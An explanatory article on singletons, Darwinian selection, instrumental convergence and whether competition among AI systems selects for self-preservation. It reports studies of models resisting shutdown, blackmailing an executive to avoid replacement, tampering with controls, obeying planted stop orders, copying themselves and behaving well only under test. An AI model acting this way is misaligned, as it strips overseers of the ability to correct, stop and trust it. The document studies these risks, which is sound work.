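# Singletons, cosmic expansion and whether long-run competition selects values

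## What a singleton is and what selection needs

In the study of humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, which comes up mostly in two connected debates. The first is about how far a civilisation, or a superintelligent machine (an artificial mind far more capable than any human), could spread through space if nobody opposed it. The second is about the effects of competition. If many independent powers compete for a very long time, the survivors may be the ones that cared about little except surviving and expanding, and a singleton is one arrangement that might prevent this. Both debates draw on evolutionary biology, the theory of rational agents and cosmology, and much of the disagreement is about what the terms from those fields imply.

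### One agency at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrows the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In his usage, the single agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation existed within reach. One universe could still contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

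The definition is very broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as the agency. A moral code could also produce a singleton if it required followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can check on each other, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread until it is universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate what society does, the result is a singleton.

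A singleton need not involve superintelligence or be a single mind. Its inhabitants could pursue conflicting goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do, and a machine in charge might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that hardly anyone would notice it. According to Bostrom, all forms of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples include arms races, a wasteful race to settle space, and evolutionary pathways with terrible endpoints, which a singleton could avoid by deliberately changing which traits are advantageous.

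Later usage is somewhat narrower. Under the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the concept, humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. A planet united only by a moral code might not do so in situations the code did not cover. For questions about long-run competition, the first of Bostrom's two powers provides the more useful test, which is whether anything actually prevents rivals from arising.

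Bostrom contrasted singletons with uncoordinated competition from the beginning. In *Singleton and programming*, a mailing-list post of November 1998, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition, but that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. His counterexample was the economist Robin Hanson's Darwinian race to colonise space, which would waste resources on a global scale and so could not happen under a singleton. Bostrom wrote that the hypothesis does not specify what the efficiency is for. A singleton might adopt any of a large number of goals.

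The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to the historical growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies that might help, such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence. An agency with a decisive technological lead could also use it to stop others from catching up. He noted that cryptography might make a singleton less likely, at least one that relies on strong central control. The historical argument seems the weakest of these. The trend has produced larger units, but there have always been several at the top, and rivalry is one obvious reason for units to merge. The last step, from a few powers to one, would have to happen without pressure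 from an outside rival.

Bostrom also thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if security technology let it prevent every internal challenge. That stability would be harmful if the singleton were bad. In a divided world, a badly run state loses ground to its neighbours, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A singleton would have no neighbours to create these pressures, so Bostrom suggested that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself.

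This kind of stability means that a singleton stays in power, but nothing in the definition guarantees that its aims stay the same. A world government could fend off every challenger for a million years and end up pursuing something its founders would have hated. Such unintended change in the aims of an agent or institution is called value drift, and it can happen with or without selection.

### The conditions for selection

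Selection is change in a population's make-up that occurs because some heritable variants last longer or multiply faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. (The rate at which a variant persists and multiplies in a given environment is its fitness.)
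3. Fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin's list does not mention genes, and he says explicitly that inheritance can be cultural. The list does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. The share of a population that holds a particular value could fall in the same way, even if those who hold it never fight anyone or run short of anything.

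Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrects the list in ways that make it easier to satisfy. Offspring must inherit the trait, but fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall people have more children in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children people have. Copying can also be poor, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. Variation need not be random, and Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important line between natural and artificial selection, so a breeder's deliberate choices count too.

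*Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on extending natural selection to non-living systems, cautions that the recipe still depends on biological concepts, and that "individuals" and "heritable differences" need more formal definitions first. This makes the recipe harder to apply to firms, programs or civilisations. A civilisation's offspring, for example, are much harder to identify than a bacterium's, and it is unclear whether a daughter colony with a new constitution would count.

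A worked example shows how much a small difference can do. Suppose one member in a million carries a variant, and carriers leave 1% more descendants per generation than everyone else. As Barton (2016) points out in lecture notes on population genetics, it is often simplest to follow the ratio of the two types, because with constant fitnesses that ratio multiplies by the same factor every generation. Here the factor is 1.01, so:

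ratio after t generations = (1 / 999,999) × 1.01^t

The carriers make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which gives t = ln(999,999) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. For about the first 690, they remain rarer than one in a thousand, and an observer could easily miss them. Growing from a tenth of the population to nine tenths takes only about 440 generations. Reaching half the population takes about 145 generations with a 10% advantage and about 13,800 with a 0.1% advantage.

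How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. If a generation lasts a week, 1,390 of them take under 27 years. If it lasts ten thousand years, they take about 14 million, which is still short by the standards of cosmology. But selection can't change anything without variation. If there are no carriers, the ratio starts at zero and stays there however many times it is multiplied by 1.01.

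The formula leaves out luck. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* restates a classical rule of thumb: in the standard model, a single new variant with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of eventually taking over. For a 1% advantage that is about 2%, so a lone carrier's line will usually die out while it is still rare. If there are a thousand carriers, their lines are very unlikely to all die out. Selection is therefore close to dependable in large populations, but it would be much less so among a dozen civilisations.

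### Multiplying and merely lasting

"Survival of the fittest" can refer to two different processes, which Godfrey-Smith's examples separate. In one, nobody reproduces, and B individuals die off faster than A individuals because they are worse at fighting disease. In the other, every individual splits into two, so all leave the same number of offspring, but the As split every day and the Bs every two days. The As therefore double daily while the Bs grow by a factor of about 1.41 a day, and after ten days a population that began half A and half B is 97% A.

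Lower mortality and higher fertility can have the same effect on a variant's share of the population. *Substitution load revisited*, on the number of deaths that selection requires, notes that reduced fertility is mathematically equivalent to increased mortality. But the two can leave populations of very different sizes. Suppose that carriers of the one-in-a-million variant never die, that everyone else dies at a rate of 1% per period, and that there are no births. The carriers reach half the population after about 1,375 periods, almost exactly as before, but by then only two individuals remain for every million at the start. Selection through survival alone can therefore leave a universe sparsely populated by durable things, because filling it requires reproduction.

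Whether persistence alone counts as selection is disputed. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees with those who say that culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient alone. Some defenders of the Gaia hypothesis, on which life as a whole regulates the Earth's environment for its own benefit, argue that a biosphere can evolve simply by persisting. Hermida and Okasha (2025) discuss this hypothesis in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*. They accept that persistence alone can drive selection, and that entities which never reproduce could still vary by acquiring changes over time. But they add that such selection can only maintain a trait or make it more common, not explain how it arose. It also needs a population whose members vary, so it cannot select among biospheres when there is only one.

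They borrow an example to explain why. Suppose all the children in a school class are good at music. They may each have had intensive lessons, or the school may have admitted only children who passed a music exam. Lessons explain why a particular child plays well rather than badly, while the exam explains why the class contains these children and no others. Darwinian explanations are of the second sort. A singleton with no rivals is like a single child having lessons. It may change a great deal, and for the worse, but rivals are not replacing it. An observer could also learn little from its survival, because a single case can't show whether a trait helped or the singleton was just lucky.

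A singleton can still contain populations. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that spreads inside cells at the expense of the normal type, while cells left with only the mutant type die. Selection within cells therefore favours the mutant, while selection among organisms opposes it. Tumours are a more familiar case, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out normal ones in a body that needs to keep both in check. A singleton full of competing regions, firms or copied programs would face the same difficulty and would have to control which of its parts grow. The variety that Bostrom recommends as insurance would supply the variation that selection needs. Extending this reasoning to larger units calls for some caution, because Lewontin observed in 1970 that biologists widely accepted selection above and below the level of the individual with almost no direct evidence.

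### Why different aims can lead to the same behaviour

Selection affects which agents remain, and it favors survival and growth. A separate argument concludes that agents would also choose to pursue these. It starts by distinguishing final values, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it wants as a means to something else.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Such systems would try to improve themselves, to acquire resources and use them efficiently, to protect themselves from harm, and in almost all cases to protect their utility functions (the formal statement of what they aim at) from modification. A later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the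 example of a robot with one innocuous-sounding goal, to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off because it would then win no games, even though it places no value on its own existence.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, for example, but we don't say they have a drive to do so. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Together, the two theses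 imply that a superintelligence might want something as odd as the digits of pi and still seek resources much as other agents would.

Bostrom's list of convergent values covers self-preservation, better cognition, better technology, resources and goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so whatever those goals are, it has a reason to prevent changes to them, including value drift. Bostrom thinks this reason is more basic than survival for software that can copy itself or switch bodies, since the same goals can carry on in another copy. An agent might still change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, because it wants to become more compassionate, or because part of its goal takes up more storage than its likely importance justifies.

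The argument about resources is strongest for a singleton. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet and faces no rivals could have reason to expand into space. It could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers to work out better ways to run it. The returns would diminish steeply, but expansion would also take far less effort once a single self-replicating probe could start it. He adds that a singleton might still forgo a particular technology because it sees no use for it, fears for its own internal stability, or has a final value that forbids it.

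*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a goal's usefulness does not show how far an agent will go to pursue it. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap earlier in the argument for instrumental convergence. Agents usually have many final goals, so showing that self-preservation serves one of them does not show that it serves the whole set. For example, a parent may have every personal reason to stay alive and still run into a burning house to save a child.

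Both objections have force against predictions about ordinary agents in ordinary situations, but less against predictions about a singleton, if Tarsney (2025) is right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney formalises the claim that power is a convergent goal. He concludes that the claim contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a would-be singleton is such an agent.

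### Four kinds of value

Instrumental convergence and selection both point towards survival and expansion, but they have opposite implications for an agent's final values. An agent that expands for instrumental reasons keeps its final values and has a reason to guard them, whereas selection can replace agents with others that want something else. How exposed a value is to selection depends on how it affects survival. Selection works only through what agents do, so it cannot favour either of two agents that have different final values but behave identically.

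1. Some values aim at survival or expansion directly. An agent might want as many copies of itself as possible, for their own sake.
2. Some values need survival as a means. A civilisation that wants there to be great art a billion years from now must still exist, or have a successor that agrees with it, and so must the agent computing pi.
3. Some values limit how an agent may pursue survival. It might refuse to settle inhabited planets, for instance, or to create minds that would suffer, even where this would speed up its growth.
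4. Some values oppose survival. An agent might want its own line to end. Bostrom gives a milder example, of a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for very long.

The last group is the easiest to predict, since such agents tend to remove themselves even without rivals. Values that aim at survival look safest. It is an open question whether values that merely need survival do any worse, because a patient agent that wants great art might postpone the art and expand as fast as one that only wants to expand. The effect of values that limit what an agent will do to survive is harder to predict. If agents without such a limit grow 1% faster per generation and nothing offsets this, then by the arithmetic above they go from one in a million to a majority in about 1,390 generations. But an agent known to keep its promises can make deals that others cannot, so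 the same scruple may be a handicap in one environment and an advantage in another.

Other values give an agent no stake in the future. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, so an agent that cares only about this afternoon has no such reason to be around next year. Although it doesn't oppose survival, it may not last much longer than an agent that does.

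### How far anything could reach

The remaining terms come from cosmology and determine who can be a rival to whom. An event is a particular place at a particular moment. Its future light cone is the set of all places and times that something starting there could reach without exceeding the speed of light. If space were static, a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. But space is expanding, and according to the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up. As Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe*, a light signal leaving Earth now will never reach some galaxies, because the intervening space grows too fast.

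The reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is the region that something leaving Earth now could eventually reach. It is much smaller than the observable universe, which contains everything whose light or other signals could have reached Earth by now. That light set out long ago, when its sources were closer, so astronomers can see many galaxies that nobody from Earth will ever visit. The reachable universe shrinks the longer departure is delayed. It even includes some galaxies that are already receding from Earth faster than light.

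In the very long run, each group of galaxies that gravity holds together will lose all contact with the others. On Bostrom's definition, a singleton that had spread across many groups would then be many singletons, none able to correct or threaten the rest. Ord warns that the standard model of cosmology is not settled, and that these limits may not hold if the universe's expansion is not accelerating.

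Anyone describing a scenario for the long-run future therefore has to answer two questions. Could a single agency spread through all or much of the reachable universe and keep its original values? If several agencies compete instead, do they differ in their values, pass them on, and last or multiply at different rates because of them, enough that competition would eventually remove every value that does not favour survival and expansion?

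## AI systems competing today: is self-preservation being selected?

Researchers can now study how competition affects values, at least on a small scale. AI developers release new models every few months, the models differ, and customers use some far more than others. If competition favours agents that protect their own existence, the effect should eventually show up among these systems.

### Hendrycks's argument

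The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI systems even while people are designing them. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions and claims that AI development meets them all:

1. AI systems vary. Hendrycks expects many systems to spread gradually, rather than one to take over overnight, and he expects armies, companies and private users to want different versions.
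2. Traits carry over to successors. Developers adapt old models to make new ones, and they reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch.
3. Some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt useful systems and competitors imitate them. A system could also spread because it seems more useful than it is, or because it is awkward to switch off.

Hendrycks also argues that selection favours selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He compares a system that must never break the law with one that must never get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will tend to do better wherever undetected law-breaking gives an advantage, and more firms will adopt it. Firms that insist on strict limits or close human oversight will fall behind their competitors.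 Hendrycks doubts that the usual evolutionary routes to altruism would lead AI systems to treat humans well. Reciprocity requires a partner with something to offer, and humans may have little to offer once machines outperform them. Kin selection wouldn't protect humans either, because it favours relatives and humans are not related to AI systems.

Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones, so the prediction depends on the premise about selfishness. The speed of the process is also less certain than Hendrycks suggests when he writes of millions of AI generations within a human lifetime. Suppose a generation is a released model and each takes six months to replace. A variant with a 1% advantage needs about 1,390 generations to go from one in a million to half the population, which would take almost 700 years. Commercial advantages can be far larger than 1%,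 but they presumably come mostly from price and ability. The rates Hendrycks describes would require systems that copy and modify themselves without waiting for a developer.

### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding also satisfies them, yet breeders have often favoured meekness and obedience, and people tend to kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding. As a result, many breeds are close to the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to evolutionary theory, a point on which Godfrey-Smith would agree. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal to Hendrycks's forecast about AI, because the ruthless creatures he has in mind are products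 of blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and developers can be expected to weed out systems that look selfish or deceitful. They add that AI development is also a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because engineers make large, planned changes and laboratories borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. If all the laboratories adopt the same improvement within a few months, a model may resemble its competitors about as much as its predecessor, leaving few inherited differences for selection to act on.

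Boudry and Friederich claim only that the selectors' wishes determine the outcome, not that domesticated systems are safe. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. They reject the objection that competition will override those wishes, arguing that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because of regulation and, in aviation, customers who cared about safety. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI, because a plane crash is public and investigators can usually trace its cause, whereas a tendency to resist correction might stay hidden for years. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI could fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. They deny that this makes selection blind, since breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA.

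The reply has limits, most of which they state. It fails if AI systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision, differ from one another and compete for computing time and money. It also fails if somebody deliberately sets up a contest for survival among AI systems. But even escaped systems might avoid blind selection if they were intelligent enough to plan their own development.

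A less dramatic failure could occur even with people fully in charge. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance holds as long as the traits that developers, buyers and regulators look for are unrelated or opposed to those blind selection would favour. If buyers came to prefer systems that happened to be hard to stop, domestication itself would produce self-preservation.

A selfish system that understood how people were choosing among models could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They know of no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, as it would have to if natural selection were responsible. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a selfish trait that arose some other way could still go undetected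 by developers.

### What training can and cannot select

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on characteristics they can see. The training that turns a language model into an agent has the same limit. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on what the model did, so its reasons matter only if they affect its behaviour.

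In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the behavioural selection model of AI motivations. It predicts that training will favour any motivation that produces rewarded behaviour, whether or not the motivation includes survival. For example, one coding agent might want to help its users, another might want high scores, and a third might want to stay in operation for some purpose of its own and have worked out that writing good code is the way to do so. If all three write equally good code, training won't favour any of them over the others, but they might respond very differently to a shutdown order after release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post by one of the two researchers, stresses that AIs that behave indistinguishably in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment.

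The model therefore implies that competitive training need not instil a wish to survive, and that good behaviour in training does not show that such a wish is absent. It also suggests that some resistance to shutdown could arise without any interest in survival. Training that rewards finished tasks and seldom includes an order to stop halfway could produce agents that keep working when told to stop.

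The follow-up describes the model as most useful in the short to medium term. It also acknowledges a serious omission, which is that the model does not account for the possibility that an agent might reflect on its motivations and revise them.

Training is more like the music lessons in Hermida and Okasha's school example than the entrance exam, because it changes one model step by step. A step like the exam comes later, when developers decide which models to release and customers decide which to use. A claim that competition selects for self-preservation also needs evidence from that later stage.

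### Tests of shutdown and replacement

The best-known shutdown tests date from 2025, when Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with an explicit one. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied, while xAI's Grok 4 interfered about 90% of the time even in a strict version of the test. Models also resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again.

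Two other researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, argued that the models may have been responding to conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, rather than pursuing a goal of surviving. The fall from 79 runs to 7 fits that explanation fairly well, but it doesn't obviously account for Grok 4, or for the effect of telling a model that it would never run again.

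*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. In one of the two studies behind it, researchers simulated an office and removed less harmful options, and several models tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced.

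Later work tries to distinguish a wish to survive from persistence with a task. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (*Instrumental Choices*, 2026) gave ten models seven routine computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut that policy usually forbade. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget and tampering with controls to keep a machine in use. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

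The experimenters also varied the conditions, and those results are more informative than the overall rate. When they blocked the official procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. When they permitted the shortcut but made it useless, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both permitted and useful. Describing the task as critical made no difference, and adding existential language made almost none, although a model that valued its own survival might be expected to react to such language. The models mostly tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that failed, which looks like persistence in finishing the task. Only some of the seven tasks involved shutdown or continuity, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-preservation.

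Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown itself on a much larger scale. They took records of AI agents working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown order in one of six wordings at one of ten points, and recorded what the model did next. With seven models and 150 tasks or sessions, this gave 63,000 tests. The models could also check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the openly available model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

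Some models carried on after confirming that the order was genuine, so doubt about its source cannot explain every case. Many gave no reason, and the reasons given were mostly that the order looked suspicious, that the task came first or that the work was nearly done. A wish to continue existing was not among the main categories, but Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. They tested only goals that the models received in their instructions, so a model with hidden goals from training might behave differently. Their test would also give a perfect score to a model that manipulated people into never sending the order.

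A different kind of test produced much higher rates than these orders to stop. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered 1,000 questions twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of questions on which a model favoured keeping the existing system in the first role but installing the replacement in the second, although the performance figures were the same both times. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

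Inconsistency on this scale is a real fault in a system that advises on its own replacement. Calling it self-preservation is more debatable, because the replacement has no position to preserve and a model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would also score highly. Competitive framing raised the rate, while describing the successor as a continuation of the same system lowered it. Both effects fit a bias towards the assigned role at least as well as a concern for survival.

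### Whether resistance helps a model spread

These tests establish some variation, but they leave open Lewontin's other two conditions, inheritance and differences in how widely the variants spread.

The limited evidence on inheritance does not suggest that self-preservation passes steadily from one model to the next. Migliarini and colleagues reported self-preservation rates of 31.8% for GPT-5-Chat, 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat and 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Two versions of Qwen3-30B, which share a base model, scored 76.6% and 33.2%, and the lower score belonged to the version trained to reason at length before answering. Because the trait varies so much between closely related models, it seems to depend heavily on training choices. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which presents a 1,000-case benchmark of behaviour under threats such as shutdown, links misbehaviour to a self-preservation characteristic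 within the model. If that finding holds up, researchers could track the characteristic across releases, which would test inheritance better than comparing scores.

None of the tests measures whether resistant models win more customers or leave more successors. Some indirect evidence suggests they do not. Migliarini and colleagues found that the self-preservation rate did not track scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge, so buyers who choose models for that kind of ability would not also be selecting for self-preservation. Developers can also screen models with shutdown tests before release, as Biyani and colleagues suggest. This would select against resistance, much as Boudry and Friederich expect.

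Screening may favour models that recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark tasks, 0.79 for the sessions with real developers, and 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use. Tests built from real sessions should therefore be harder for a model to spot, although these estimates do not show what the tested models themselves noticed.

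One side experiment by Biyani and colleagues suggests a commercial pressure in the other direction. Without the signature check, a model cannot easily tell its operator's order from text that a stranger has planted in a file. They planted stop orders, which the models should have ignored, in the data the models read while working. The table shows the results beside the failures to obey genuine orders on the same benchmark.

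| Model | Ignored genuine order, signature check available | Ignored genuine order, no check | Obeyed planted order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

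A business would not want an agent that halts whenever it reads a sentence telling it to. If customers avoid models that stop too easily, they may unintentionally favour models that also ignore their operators. An ordinary demand for reliability could thus stop buyers' preferences from opposing self-preservation. The signature check weakens this pressure considerably. With it, Fable 5 went from ignoring 23% of genuine orders to ignoring none, and Kimi K3 went from 29.1% to 3.9%, though DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse. Whether buyers will reward models that resist stopping therefore depends partly on how developers design the surrounding software.

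### Copying without supervision

Boudry and Friederich's worst case requires AI systems that can reproduce on their own. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined this ability with RepliBench, a set of evaluations that divides replication into component tasks. According to Uuk and colleagues, the results suggested that the models of the time could not replicate autonomously. A study by Pan and colleagues from the same year suggested otherwise. Because of this conflict, Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", a lower grade than they give the evidence for self-preservation.

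The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. RepliBench covered many separate abilities, while Pan and colleagues tested fewer but more integrated scenarios. Neither showed a model sustaining copies of itself without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, such as finding resources and avoiding detection. These results cover models up to mid-2025, and replication ability may well rise with general ability. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, cites Pan and colleagues as finding that more capable models got further through the replication steps.

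Some tests measure whether AI agents are inclined to copy themselves, not just whether they can. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent runs a computing service without being asked to copy itself, and the experimenters watch whether it starts new copies when demand is high or resources run short. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also places agents under operational pressure. It measures how often they make too many copies, and how many too many, and reports significant risks among more than 20 agents. However, an agent that starts extra copies to handle a busy service may just be doing its job badly, and the copies remain on machines that people control.

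Selection would require variation as well as successful copying. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. The same would be true of a model that made only exact copies of itself. Variation could come from copies that altered their own software, or from different models competing for the same machines. None of the studies here followed such a population long enough to see which kind of agent became more common.

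## Copied digital workers: Bostrom's two scenarios

Claims about how a population of freely copying minds would evolve still rest on reasoning, not observation. Bostrom (2004) gave an early, detailed version of this reasoning in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He considered a population of uploads, or emulations, which are software minds made by scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. An upload would think and act like the person it came from but could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly.

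Bostrom argues against the belief, which he calls Panglossian, that we can trust evolution to keep producing better things. Life on Earth did progress from single cells to minds, language and science. But observers anywhere would find such a history behind them, even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, because those planets would have no observers. Even if the progress was inevitable, it might still stop or change direction. He claims that nobody has good grounds for confidence either way, and that the bad outcomes would have only one remedy.

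### Why copying leads back to subsistence

People today do not behave as if they wanted as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in an environment without contraception and have not yet adapted to it. The low birth rate is one reason incomes have risen for two centuries. Another is that a couple can have only about one child a year, and each child takes well over a decade to mature.

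Uploads would remove both brakes. Their numbers could double in days or less, and a few of them would surely want to multiply. Resources could not keep pace for long, because the population would grow exponentially, while even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain territory only as a power of time. Average income would then fall until an upload could barely pay for the hardware it ran on. This condition is called Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who described it for human labourers. A welfare programme that guaranteed every new copy an income would go bankrupt almost at once. With no surplus, an upload that spent even a little on anything unproductive might be unable to afford its next copy or its own upkeep.

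### The outsourcers and the drudges

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they are more profitable. An upload then has a reason to drop its own arithmetic module and rent a better one when it needs to do its accounts. The same incentive applies to language and eventually to decisions about its own life, which it can leave to an executive module that studies its goals and manages its assets. Uploads can still do their own thinking as a hobby, but only as long as they can afford it.

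The resulting society might contain structures far more intricate and capable than any person, without any of them being conscious. Bostrom fears that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to silicon minds, which he thinks would matter as much as any others if they were conscious. People already treat corporations and states as complex structures with no value of their own, closing them down without regret when they no longer serve anyone.

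The scenario depends on minds being divisible into modules that work well separately. A mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom concedes this and replies that human-style minds may be best only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also requires that the work can be done without consciousness. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether whatever makes an executive module good at running a life also makes it conscious. If it does, outsourcing would change who is conscious without eliminating consciousness.

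His other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, assumes less. The workers may stay conscious, but they spend their entire existence on repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help uploads. They would disappear if play took time away from work and brought in less than it cost.

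Play might still be useful as a signal. A peacock's tail is useful to the peacock because a weak bird could not grow one, and a party or a poem may likewise advertise health, wealth or wit. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also provide better evidence of its qualities using fewer resources, much as banks now check a borrower's financial statements rather than their clothes. Finally, a signal that uses up resources need not be valuable in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

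A small experiment has since shown that competition can remove something valuable without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents a new arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before its task. They earned money for every answer, right or wrong. One market charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. The agents did not know the payment rule and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming.

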